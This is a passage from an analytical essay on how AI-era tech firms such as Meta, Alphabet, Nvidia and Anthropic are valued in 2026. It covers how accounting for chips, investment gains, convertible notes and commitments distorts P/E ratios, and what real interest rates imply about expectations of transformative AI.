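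Data services also define the P/E in their own ways. After the third-quarter results, with the shares at about $619, Morningstar's *Meta Platforms Inc Class A META* showed a "normalized" P/E of 15.6, which leaves out unusual items. Multiplying the third quarter's profit before the charge by four gives $29.60 a share, or a P/E of 21 at that price. Morningstar's ratio implies a yearly profit of about $40 a share, so Morningstar must also use a different period or make other adjustments.

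Meta's forward P/E fell from 25.7 on 22 October 2025 (Stock Analysis, *Meta Platforms, Inc. (META)*, 2025) to 17.6 on 18 June 2026, according to the same site. The share price dropped 21% between those dates, from $733 to $577, but the analysts' profit forecast implied by the two ratios rose 15%. Investors may have doubted the forecasts, or thought that profits from new data centres would be worth less than the cash Meta spent on them.

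Meta's shareholders have reacted to spending plans before. In 2022, when the company was investing heavily in virtual reality and advertising was weak, its market capitalisation fell by two-thirds and its trailing P/E dropped to 14. The shares almost tripled the next year, after Meta cut costs and advertising recovered. Local 10's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) reports that they slid in October 2025 after the company forecast much higher expenses for 2026.

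The reaction in October 2026 was less clear. Gerut reports that Meta's shares rose more than 5% in the hours after the results, but by the next morning they were down 3%. Moadel (2026), in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, blames the spending forecast. Meta had raised only the bottom of its range, from $130 billion to $135 billion, so it's unclear how much of the reversal was due to spending. Meyer (2026), in *Meta-Aktie im Komplett-Check*, reports that the shares were still under pressure by late November despite strong results and a low P/E.

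Meta is also borrowing more, and had $83.66 billion of long-term debt at the end of June 2026. The difference between its enterprise value and market capitalisation on Stock Analysis implies that it went from $29 billion of net cash at the end of 2024 to about $6 billion of net debt in June 2026. This net debt is small for a company worth about $1.5 trillion, so Meta's shareholders face little of the debt risk that CoreWeave's do.

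### Software firms and the fear of replacement

Established software firms such as Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow sell subscriptions, often priced by the number of employees who use a program. Customers usually renew, and another copy costs almost nothing to supply. AI threatens this model because a customer might use a coding agent to build its own replacement, or keep the program but need fewer employees. Under per-user pricing, a customer with 20% fewer users would pay about 20% less.

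Software multiples were already falling in 2025. Adobe's sales grew by about 11% that year, as they had the year before, but its share price fell from $445 to $350 and its trailing P/E from 36 to 21. The earlier P/E would have been about 30 if Adobe's 2024 earnings had not been reduced by a $1 billion fee for abandoning its purchase of Figma, a design-software firm. Salesforce and ServiceNow also lost more than a fifth of their value in 2025 while their sales kept growing. In early February 2026 software shares fell sharply again, after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude agents do legal, sales and other office work.

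Lower expected growth or a higher required return could explain these falls. A software firm that grows 5% a year and earns 25% on new investment would have a forward P/E of 20 at a 9% discount rate. The table shows three changes that would each reduce it to 14.

| What changes | Before | After | Return to a buyer at the lower price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected growth | 5% | 2.6% | 9% a year |
| Required return | 9% | 10.7% | 10.7% a year |
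| Yearly chance that AI wipes out the business | 0% | 1.5% | 10.7% a year while it survives, 9% on average |

Even a 1.5% chance of ruin each year, or about 14% over ten years, is enough to cut a company's share price by 30%. This chance mainly lowers expected profit, although people often call it "higher risk". The discount rate need not rise much, because investors can offset some of the danger by owning other shares. For example, an event that ruined Adobe might well enrich an AI lab.

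If growth has slowed to 2.6%, the shares are fairly priced at a P/E of 14. If investors have overestimated the chance of replacement, buyers will earn a higher return than they require. Next year's profit forecast would be almost the same under all three explanations, so it can't show which is right. Renewal rates and the number of paid users are better early evidence.

Investors still value some software companies highly. On 11 October 2026 Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, traded at 87 times sales, and the security firm CrowdStrike at 52 times. Investors seem to expect AI to increase demand for both companies' products.

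### The groups on one date

Those two ratios come from a list by the market commentator Charlie Bilello, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Price-to-Sales Ratios Across Big Tech* (2026). The table estimates each trailing P/E by dividing the price-to-sales ratio by the net margin from the company's 2025 accounts, which run to January 2026 for Nvidia and to May 2025 for Oracle. The forward P/E assumes that profit grows for another year as fast as sales did in those accounts, so it's an illustration rather than an analysts' forecast. The last column leaves out leases.

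| 11 October 2026 | Price-to-sales | Net margin | Trailing P/E | Revenue growth | Forward P/E at the same growth | Cash or debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (AI lab and other businesses) | 103 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Palantir (software) | 87 | 36% | 240 | 56% | 154 | net cash |
| Nvidia (chips) | 19 | 56% | 34 | 65% | 21 | net cash |
| Alphabet (cloud) | 10 | 33% | 30 | 15% | 26 | net cash |
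| Meta (social media) | 8 | 30% | 27 | 22% | 22 | net cash |
| Oracle (software and data centres) | 6 | 22% | 28 | 8% | 26 | net debt |
| Amazon (cloud and retail) | 4 | 11% | 37 | 12% | 33 | net cash |

SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, so its earlier accounts are for a different company. Its price-to-sales ratio also depends on the sales period used. Bilello used sales over the past twelve months, before SpaceX's revenue jumped in the third quarter. With that quarter's sales multiplied by four, the ratio was only about 33 on 19 November. Anthropic wasn't trading yet in October, but five weeks later it sold shares at 42 times its sales over the past four quarters. Oracle represents data-centre operators. CoreWeave has no P/E, and its enterprise value would be about 10 times trailing sales at a share price of $100.

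The companies' ranking depends on the measure. Amazon has the lowest price-to-sales ratio in the table but the second-highest P/E, because its retail business keeps so little of its revenue as profit. Nvidia's price-to-sales ratio is nearly five times Amazon's, but its forward P/E is the lowest in the table because it keeps more than half of its revenue as profit and is growing fast. Whether Nvidia's stock is really cheap depends on whether that growth lasts.

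Bilello rounds the ratios, so some of these differences may be smaller than they look. Amazon's ratio of 4 could be from 3.5 to 4.5, which gives a trailing P/E between 32 and 42. Rounding could therefore explain the whole gap in trailing P/E between Amazon and Nvidia, but not the gap between Amazon and Meta.

Meta and Oracle had almost the same trailing P/E, for nearly opposite reasons. Oracle's sales had grown only 8%, so investors paying 28 times earnings were counting on much faster growth once AI customers filled its new data centres. Meta's sales had grown 22%, and 27 is a modest multiple for a company that can keep that up, so its investors were allowing for slower growth or for data centres that reduce its margin. Disappointing demand for AI would hurt Oracle more, because it has to repay its debt whether or not the customers arrive, while Meta could cut its spending and still have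 its advertising business.

### Is Anthropic another Facebook?

When Anthropic's shares slipped below their offer price in November 2026, some experts compared the company with Facebook (now Meta). Chittum reports that Facebook's shares fell below their $38 offer price on the second day of trading in 2012 and reached a low of $17.55 that September. They didn't recover to $38 until the summer of 2013, after the company had proved it could make money from phone ads. Scott Berg, the Needham analyst with a $150 price target for Anthropic, told Chittum that Facebook's shares then had a "massive three to four year run".

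The two companies were very different at listing. The table counts employees' share awards in both valuations.

| At the offer price | Facebook, May 2012 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $104bn | $1.49tn |
| Price-to-sales, past four quarters | 26 | 42 |
| Price-to-sales, the year ahead | 19 (actual sales) | 11 (Goldman's 2027 forecast) |
| Trailing P/E | 107 | none |
| Operating margin, latest quarter | 36% | –3% |
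| Revenue compared with a year earlier | 1.45 times | 12 times |
| Lowest price after listing | $17.55 (–54%) | $73.85 (–11%), by early December |

Facebook was expensive but already very profitable. Its P/E of 107 meant that investors expected profit to multiply, which it later did. Anthropic cost more relative to past sales and had no profit, so its investors also had to believe that it would eventually earn a good margin. But it was growing far faster. If Goldman's forecast is right, Anthropic's investors paid less for each dollar of the following year's sales than Facebook's did.

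Facebook and Anthropic have also had different problems. In 2012, Facebook's users were moving from computers to phones, where it showed few advertisements, but it could add more at little extra cost. Phones' share of its advertising revenue rose from 14% in the third quarter of 2012 to 41% in the second quarter of 2013. Anthropic has many paying customers, but its spending on computing grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter. More sales won't fix that unless Anthropic uses less computing for each dollar of revenue.

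The price histories don't match well either. Facebook's shares stayed below their offer price for more than a year, while Anthropic's rose back above theirs within days and closed at about $121 on 3 December. A fall as deep as Facebook's would have taken Anthropic's shares to about $38, or 19 times past sales.

Facebook and Anthropic both listed with most of their shares locked up. Facebook's share price hit its low a few weeks after the first of its early investors became free to sell, and Anthropic's main lock-ups have yet to end. But Facebook's shares rose on the day of its next large release, in November 2012.

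Facebook is also a flattering comparison, because people remember its recovery. Zynga, which made games played on Facebook, went public five months before Facebook at $10 a share and also lost more than half its value in its first year. Take-Two, another games company, bought it in 2022 for $9.86 a share, so investors who bought at the IPO price and held for a decade still lost money.

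## How does accounting distort the comparison?

The P/Es in the previous sections mostly use reported profits. But two companies with identical cash flows can report different profits, because accounting rules require companies to estimate some costs and treat similar costs differently. Many of the examples below are from Alphabet, because it buys and sells chips, trains models and owns part of Anthropic.

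### How long does a chip last?

A company that buys chips spreads their cost over the years it expects to use them, deducting part of it from earnings each year. This deduction is called depreciation. Suppose a company worth $1.6 trillion earns $80 billion a year before depreciation and has just bought $120 billion of chips. If it spreads the cost over six years, it deducts $20 billion a year and earns $60 billion, so its P/E is 26.7. If it uses three years, it deducts $40 billion a year and earns $40 billion, so its P/E is 40. Its cash flow is the same either way, ignoring tax.

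The gap closes if the company stops increasing its spending. If it buys $120 billion of chips every year, the yearly charge with a three-year life reaches $120 billion in the third year and stays there. With a six-year life, the charge is $60 billion in the third year and reaches $120 billion in the sixth. Assuming a longer life therefore raises profits most when spending is growing rapidly.

*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle used to spread the cost of servers over three or four years and now use five or six. But in early 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster, while Meta raised the assumed life of most of its servers to five and a half.

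Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, called this practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimates that the big companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, because Nvidia brings out new chips every two or three years. The effect would be largest at Oracle and Meta, whose 2028 profits would be overstated by 26.9% and 20.8%, according to The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*. If Burry is right, a P/E of 20 on reported 2028 profit would rise to about 25 for Oracle and 24 for Meta once profits were corrected.

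Cooper doesn't think the lifetimes are unreasonable. Under accounting rules, equipment's lifetime depends on how long a particular company expects to use it, so two companies can use different lifetimes for the same chip. Resale value also narrows the gap between their yearly deductions. A company that buys a chip for $40,000 and expects to sell it for $16,000 after three years deducts $8,000 a year. One that expects to keep it for six years, until it is worthless, deducts $6,667. Companies also have a reason to be realistic, because they must eventually report any mistake as a cost. Amazon took charges of about $920 million when it decided to retire some equipment early.

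The chips themselves seem to last. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google's cloud business shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after Nvidia launched them. Microsoft retired a later model eight years after its launch. The companies probably bought many of these chips after the launch dates, so those chips were in use for less time than these figures suggest. At one American supercomputing centre, operators replaced 0.36% of one type of Nvidia chip and 0.82% of a newer type per year, but these rates are based on only six replacements.

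But a chip that still works may earn much less than it did when new. Suppose the $120 billion of chips bring in $50 billion in their first year after running costs, then $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion, $15 billion and $10 billion. Equal depreciation charges of $20 billion a year would give a profit of $30 billion in the first year and a loss of $10 billion in the sixth. If the charges were instead set in proportion to each year's income, the first-year profit would be only $13.6 billion. Zeoli therefore argues that cloud companies' current margins are too high even if six years is the right lifetime.

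Cooper also criticizes American rules for not requiring companies to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, which international rules do require. Suppose processors that last four years make up 70% of a server's cost, and the rest lasts ten years. If the company depreciated the parts separately, it would expense 20.5% of the server's cost in each of the first four years, compared with 16.7% if it depreciated the whole server over six years.

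A company that changes its estimate of how long its chips will last also doesn't correct its past profits. If it decides after two years that its $120 billion of chips will last four years instead of six, it must spread the remaining $80 billion over two years. Its yearly charge rises from $20 billion to $40 billion, although the right charge was $30 billion a year from the start. Its P/E is too low before the change and too high after it.

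Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter lists servers and network equipment that had cost about $148 billion. Spreading that cost over three years instead of six would add at most $25 billion to the company's yearly costs, or about 15% of its operating profit. That would raise a P/E of 20 to less than 24. The true effect is smaller, because servers more than three years old would already be fully depreciated.

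### The seller's profit comes before the buyer's cost

Suppose a chip maker spends $40 billion making chips and sells them for $100 billion. The chips last six years and bring the buyer $20 billion a year after running costs. The chip maker reports its whole profit of $60 billion in the first year, while the buyer deducts $16.7 billion a year in depreciation and reports an annual profit of $3.3 billion. Their combined profit is $63.3 billion in the first year and $3.3 billion in each of the next five.

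Now suppose the chips bring in no revenue. Unless the buyer writes them off immediately, the two companies still report a combined first-year profit of $43.3 billion, although together they have spent $40 billion on useless equipment. During a building boom, this timing lowers the P/Es of both groups, so healthy combined profits are weak evidence that the spending will pay off.

Alphabet spent $80.6 billion on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but deducted only $13.6 billion in depreciation from its profit. It also had $122.8 billion of assets that it had not yet put to use and so had not begun to depreciate. If 60% of these are servers that last six years and the rest are buildings that last 25, they will add about $14 billion a year to depreciation, raising it by about half. They should also bring in revenue, but no one knows how much.

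Alphabet has also started selling some of its own TPU chips. It reports revenue from renting out a chip gradually, but when it sells one, it reports most of the revenue as soon as the customer takes control. It expects most of the revenue from its existing sales agreements to come in 2027. A forward P/E based on 2027 profit will therefore look lower than one based on a year with fewer chip sales.

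### When a stake in a lab counts as profit

Alphabet and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, and Alphabet also owns shares in SpaceX. American rules require a company to value listed shares at the market price every quarter. It can value unlisted shares at cost, adjusted whenever someone buys similar shares at a different price. Any change in value goes into net profit, even if the company hasn't sold the shares.

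In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported gains of $99.0 billion on its shareholdings, of which only $278 million came from shares it sold. After tax, the gains added $77.1 billion to profit, or $6.26 of the $9.11 in earnings per share, according to Fortune (2026). Most of the gains came from Alphabet's stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX. We can't tell how much came from each, partly because SpaceX went public during the quarter and its shares moved from one category in Alphabet's accounts to another.

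In the next quarter, Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% from a year earlier but its net profit fell 24%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The company lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings, compared with a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026) reports that the loss reduced profit per share by 55 cents.

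The table uses Alphabet's closing share price of $324.89 on 28 October, from 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), and multiplies each quarter's profit by four.

| Alphabet, 2026 | Profit per share | P/E | Profit without gains and losses on stakes | P/E without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $9.11 | 8.9 | $2.85 | 28.5 |
| Third quarter | $2.12 | 38.3 | $2.67 | 30.4 |

Alphabet's P/E based on reported profit more than quadruples from one quarter to the next at the same share price, but it hardly changes if profit excludes gains and losses on its stakes in other companies.

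The trailing P/E is also misleading. According to OpenCapital (2026), Alphabet had a market capitalisation of $4.15 trillion and a P/E of 17 on 27 August, which implies a yearly profit of about $244 billion. Gains on shareholdings contributed about $114 billion of that after tax, assuming Alphabet paid the same tax rate on them in every quarter and had no gains in the last quarter of 2025. Without these gains, profit would have been about $130 billion and the P/E about 32.

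An analyst who excludes gains on Alphabet's stakes in other companies from its earnings should also subtract the value of those stakes from its market value, since anyone who buys Alphabet shares is paying for the stakes as well. At the end of June, Alphabet's SpaceX shares were worth $94 billion, and its main holdings in unlisted companies, mostly a stake in one of them, were worth $124 billion. Subtracting both lowers the P/E from 32 to about 30.

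Amazon has the same problem. Its second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion before tax from outside its operations, mostly from Anthropic, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Booked a $53.4 Billion Gain, Mostly From Anthropic*. Microsoft instead uses the equity method for its stake in OpenAI, so it reports a share of OpenAI's profit or loss as its own. OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net profit by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025. A stake in a successful but unprofitable lab can therefore lower one owner's P/E and raise another's.

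These swings will probably become more frequent. Anthropic is now listed, so its owners have to value their stakes at its share price at the end of every quarter instead of waiting for a new funding round.

### Anthropic's $72 billion charge

About $72 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026 was a non-cash charge for its convertible notes, according to Damodaran.

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 million and can convert the loan into 10 million shares. If the share price rises to $50, those shares are worth $500 million. If the company has to revalue the note, it records a debt of $500 million and a loss of $400 million, although it has paid nothing. The losses end when the investor converts the note, because the debt then becomes shares.

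The loss is real because the other shareholders will own a smaller part of the company. An analyst should add the charge back to profit and add the 10 million shares to the share count. Deducting the charge as well would count the same cost twice, and ignoring both would make the company look cheaper than it is.

Even without the $72 billion, Anthropic lost more than $8 billion. Damodaran calls this an operating loss, but Anthropic put its operating loss at $693 million. The other $8 billion or so must have come from items outside its operations, so the smaller figure is a better starting point for judging how well its business is doing.

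Alphabet's legal penalties, like Meta's, come too often to leave out of its profit. It recorded $3.5 billion for a European fine in the third quarter of 2025 and $2.1 billion for a Swedish court judgment in the second quarter of 2026. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports another $1.0 billion for two European fines in the third quarter of 2026. These charges total $6.6 billion in five quarters, and an analyst can spread them over several years.

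### Research, training and pay in shares

Companies generally have to deduct research costs immediately, even if the research will bring in revenue for years. *Where Anthropic's Revenue Goes, and Why It Matters* (Hawthorne, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.4 billion went to serving paying customers and $6.5 billion went to training, research and free use. Anthropic deducted the full $6.5 billion before the new models had earned much.

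Suppose Anthropic could spread the $6.5 billion over one year, and had spent half as much in the previous six months and spread that too. Its cost for the first half would have been $4.9 billion, turning its operating loss of $0.7 billion into a profit of $0.9 billion. If it had spent the same amount in both periods, spreading the cost would not have changed its profit. The rule therefore lowers the profit of labs that are increasing their research spending, which raises their P/E or leaves them without one.

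A longer lifetime would increase profit further but would be hard to defend for models that customers abandon within a year. Part of the $6.5 billion also paid for free use, which isn't an investment in a model. This correction is therefore much smaller than you might expect from labs' training budgets.

Pay in shares has the opposite effect when companies leave it out of adjusted earnings, because official profit counts it as a cost. Alphabet's pay in shares was $14.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so leaving it out would have raised operating profit by 18%.

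Share awards can cost a company cash, although companies that exclude share pay point out that they don't pay it in cash. Alphabet spent $12.1 billion in the first half of 2026 on payments related to employees' share awards. In June it arranged to sell up to $40 billion of new shares over time, mainly to cover taxes on these awards. In the first half of 2025, it spent $28.3 billion on buying back shares, about as much as it now awards to employees in a year. It bought back none in the first half of 2026, so nothing offset the new shares.

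To compare a P/E based on Alphabet's GAAP profit with one based on a neocloud's adjusted earnings, an analyst has to treat stock-based compensation the same way in both.

### Promises that are not yet debts

A company that signs a contract to buy chips in 2029 normally records no debt until the supplier delivers them. It also records no debt for a data centre lease that hasn't begun. These commitments don't affect today's profit, and enterprise value leaves them out, so investors can't see them in either P/E or EV/EBITDA.

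Alphabet's promises grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026.

| Alphabet's commitments | End of June 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | $707.0bn | $924.4bn |
| Leases that have not started | $85.2bn | $130.5bn |
| Guarantees for data centres and power equipment | $51.4bn | $98.5bn |

For comparison, Alphabet's long-term debt was $98.2 billion in June. Alphabet will receive chips, electricity and other goods in return for its purchase commitments, so adding them all to that debt would be a mistake. It loses money only if these goods are worth less than it agreed to pay. By September, customers had also committed to pay Alphabet $567.7 billion. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google would make up about a fifth of that total if it includes all of them.

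The guarantees are more like insurance. Alphabet has promised to cover certain data centre payments if the tenant defaults, and can then take over the lease. In June it valued this obligation at $815 million, although its maximum possible payout was $43.8 billion. The lower figure is reasonable if few tenants default, but they are most likely to default when demand for computing is weak, which is also when Alphabet would have the least use for their data centres.

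Anthropic's accounts show even less of what its growth requires. Damodaran notes that it rents most of its computing capacity, so little investment in computing appears in its capital expenditure or debt. Its return on capital will therefore look much better than that of a lab that earns the same profit but buys its computers.

### Suppliers that finance their customers

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, which then spends $10 billion on the cloud company's computers. If providing the computing costs $6 billion, the cloud company reports revenue of $10 billion and a profit of $4 billion. The investment doesn't reduce that profit because it is recorded as an asset, not an expense. At a P/E of 25, the profit adds $100 billion to the cloud company's market capitalisation, although the company has so far paid out $6 billion more than it has received.

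The stake may repay the investment many times over if the lab succeeds. If the lab fails, the cloud company loses the $10 billion, but only after years of reporting higher profits. The cloud company also reports a gain on its stake if other investors value the lab more highly in the meantime.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers finance it in this way. Google, for example, paid $10.0 billion for Anthropic shares in March. That money could have provided at most 22% of Google Cloud's $44.8 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, and only if Anthropic had spent all of it on Google's computers by June.

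Alphabet's contracts for future years also include sales to companies it partly owns. One is a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake, according to Rijo. Because Google doesn't control Crux AI, it can count what the venture pays as revenue from an outside customer. The contract is about 3% of the total value of Alphabet's contracts for future years, so it makes little difference to the company's valuation.

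### Sales through partners

Labs sell some of their models through cloud companies, which keep part of what customers pay. Suppose customers spend $100 million on a lab's models through a cloud company that keeps $25 million. The lab can report $100 million as revenue and $25 million as a cost (gross reporting), or report only $75 million as revenue (net reporting). Its profit is the same either way, so its P/E doesn't change. But if the lab is worth $1 billion, its price-to-sales ratio is 10 with gross reporting and 13.3 with net reporting.

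Whether a company counts the full sale or only its own share as revenue depends on who controls the product before the customer gets it. Alphabet uses both methods. When it places advertisements on other companies' websites, it counts everything the advertiser pays, because it controls the advertising space and sets the price. When someone buys an app in its store, it counts only its commission, because it is helping the app's developer make a sale. Its revenue from advertisements on other companies' websites and apps was $7.3 billion in the second quarter, and it passed most of that on to them. Counting only its own share of that money would have cut its total revenue by 3% to 6% without changing its profit.

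The difference could be larger for labs. Anthropic counts sales through partners in full (gross), while OpenAI has usually counted only its own share (net). If 40% of a lab's sales go through partners who keep a quarter, its gross revenue is 11% higher than its net revenue. Its profit margin also changes, since a profit of $15 million is 15% of $100 million in gross revenue but 16.7% of $90 million in net revenue. An analyst who applies one lab's price-to-sales ratio to another should first put both labs' revenue on the same basis, which requires knowing how much the partners keep.

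### What an analyst can correct

The table applies several of these corrections to Alphabet, using its market capitalisation of $4.15 trillion on 27 August and an assumed tax rate of 21% on changes in depreciation and share pay.

| How an analyst measures yearly profit | Profit | P/E |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | $244bn | 17 |
| Without gains on stakes | $130bn | 32 |
| Without gains, and leaving out share pay | $153bn | 27 |
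| Without gains, with a three-year life for servers | at least $110bn | at most 38 |
| Without gains, if replacing equipment costs twice as much as depreciation | $103bn | 40 |

Gains on stakes distort the comparison far more than the assumed lifetime of chips, although Burry's criticism of the latter has received much more attention. The gains are also the easiest distortion to remove, because Alphabet reports them separately.

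The last row uses a measure that the investor Warren Buffett called "owner earnings". It starts with profit, adds back depreciation and subtracts what the company must spend to keep its competitive position. Alphabet doesn't report that required spending, so the figure in the table is only an illustration.

Without the gains, Alphabet's P/E ranges from 27 to 40, depending on the other choices. Every profitable company in the previous section's October table except Palantir had a trailing P/E in that range. Small differences between these companies' P/Es therefore mean little unless an analyst makes the same corrections for all of them.

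Free cash flow doesn't depend on estimates of how long chips last, but it can also mislead. Alphabet's was $4.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so its market capitalisation was almost 490 times its annualised free cash flow. Most of its capital expenditure was for growth, so this multiple makes the shares look far more expensive than they are. But Alphabet had also received $29.1 billion of property and equipment that it had not yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Paying those bills sooner would have made its free cash flow negative.

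Some corrections need information that companies don't publish. For *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, had to reconstruct Meta's collection of AI chips from public statements and assumptions. He explains that prices for used chips are only a rough check, because few people trade them and shortages can push prices up. Outsiders also can't see how much a chip earns inside a company like Meta, which combines it with software, data and engineers' work.

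Rajgopal also warns against treating a chip's age as proof that it was a good investment. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Even if he is right, that hardware may earn less than investors could have earned elsewhere.

The accounts may never show such a failure. American rules require a company to write down equipment only if the total undiscounted cash it expects the equipment to generate is less than the equipment's book value. Suppose a company has chips on its books at $100 billion and expects them to bring in $20.2 billion a year for five years, or $101 billion in total. It doesn't have to write them down, although at a 10% discount rate they are worth only about $77 billion.

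## Do market prices imply that AI will transform the economy?

The technology sector trades at about 17 times forecast profit, and some people take this ordinary multiple as evidence that investors doubt AI will multiply the world's output within a few decades. They argue that AI shares would cost far more if investors expected such growth. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) contains an early version of this argument. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and AI that replaced most human work could raise it tenfold or more. Investors who expected that would have pushed up both interest rates and the prices of AI-related assets.

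Interest rates are a better guide than share prices to whether markets expect AI to transform the economy. A boom could raise profits enormously without raising price-to-earnings ratios, because it could also raise interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today.

### Why a boom would raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors would demand much higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, if they expected either of two extreme outcomes from AI. One is growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the usual rate, and the other is human extinction.

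Someone who expects to be ten times richer in 2040 has little reason to save for 2040, and someone who expects to be dead by then has none. Either way people save less, and borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract the remaining savings. The standard formula for this, the Ramsey rule, is

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and ρ combines impatience with the yearly risk of death. The parameter σ measures how willing people are to postpone consumption in return for a higher rate. If σ is low, people want a steady standard of living, and they will save for a future in which they will be rich anyway only if the rate is very high.

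With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about five percentage points to the rate, even without any growth.

Uncertainty pulls the other way, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. If growth varies around its average, the formula becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

where Var is the variance of growth. Suppose σ is 0.5 and investors become so unsure about growth that its standard deviation rises from almost nothing to 20 percentage points. The real rate falls by eight points, which is enough to cancel the effect of a four-point rise in expected growth.

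### What higher rates would do to multiples

Suppose a company pays out all its profit, which grows as fast as the economy. Growth is normally 2% a year after inflation and investors require a real return of 7%, so the forward P/E is 20. Investors then learn that the economy will grow 30% a year for ten years before growth returns to 2%. The table shows the new forward P/E if the required return rises during those ten years as the Ramsey rule predicts.

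| | Required return during the boom | Forward P/E |
|---|---|---|
| Rates don't react | 7% | 166 |
| σ = 2 | 21% | 53 |
| σ = 1 | 35% | 20 |
| σ = 0.5 | 63% | 4.8 |

People who infer doubt from ordinary multiples have the first row in mind. But if σ is 1, the boom doesn't change the multiple at all, and if σ is 0.5, share prices fall by three-quarters although profits are about to soar. Economists disagree about σ. Chow and colleagues note that research on asset prices typically assumes a value above 1 and research on the wider economy often assumes one below 1. (One sentence of their draft has the effect on share prices the wrong way round, but their formula and their example agree with the table.)

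AI companies might also grow faster than the economy. If σ is 1 and an AI company's profit grows 50% a year during the boom, its multiple is about 70, while the average company's is still 20. Because higher rates affect both multiples, the gap between them is better evidence than the level of either. In November 2026 the technology sector was slightly cheaper than the overall market, so investors weren't paying extra for the sector in the expectation that it would take most of the gains from such a boom.

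### The evidence and the objections

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked government bonds. Payments on these bonds rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real interest rates directly. Where professional forecasters expected one percentage point more growth over the next ten years, real yields were about 0.6 points higher. Across all their tests of changes over time, real rates rose by an average of 0.53 points when the growth forecast rose by one point. They also found that high real rates preceded faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada.

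A slope of 0.53 implies a σ of about 1.9, which would raise the multiple in the example above from 20 to about 50. If that estimate is right, ordinary multiples are evidence that investors don't expect a boom. But growth forecasts explained only 1% to 10% of the changes in real rates, and no country in the data had a growth forecast anywhere near 30%. Another study cited in the same paper puts σ at only 0.1.

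Several objections concern the theory itself. The Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth can take different forms and could consist mostly of new products. If AI will bring expensive treatments that add decades to people's lives, for example, people who expect to be rich still have a good reason to save. The same is true if people care mainly about how their consumption compares with their neighbours'. Chow and colleagues accept that growth might not raise interest rates in either case, although a risk of extinction still would.

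The economist Caleb Maresca has published models in which AI has opposite effects on interest rates, according to the newsletter Blockworks. In one, rates rise because people who expect AI to replace their labour race to own part of it before their wages disappear. In the other, rates fall even though AI greatly speeds up growth, because the gains go to owners of risky assets and the people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer.

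### Where real rates stand

The real yield on ten-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. By 2 December 2026 it had risen to 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), and four days later it was 2.95%, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026). In August 2026, Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reported that real rates in the major economies were at their highest in more than a decade.

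If the whole increase of 1.3 points since 2022 came from higher growth expectations, the slope of 0.53 would imply about 2.5 points of extra growth a year. That would roughly double normal American growth, but it is far from 30%. When Halperin made a similar comparison in March, on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He thinks rates show that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth soon, but that it would be hard to tell from rates whether they expected growth of 5% instead of 2% or 3%.

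Interest rates also can't rule out a modest chance of transformation. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that, before a bond matures, a transformation will make money irrelevant to them because they will be dead or have everything they want. The bond is then worth 10% less today. The next table shows how much that adds to a real yield that would otherwise be 2%.

| Chance of transformation before the bond is due | Added to the ten-year yield | Added to the 30-year yield |
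|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 7.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 26.4 points | 8.1 points |

A 10% chance that AI will transform the economy within 30 years would be hard to detect among the ordinary movements of long-term interest rates. On the same assumptions, the whole rise in the ten-year yield since 2022 would correspond to about a 12% chance of transformation within ten years.

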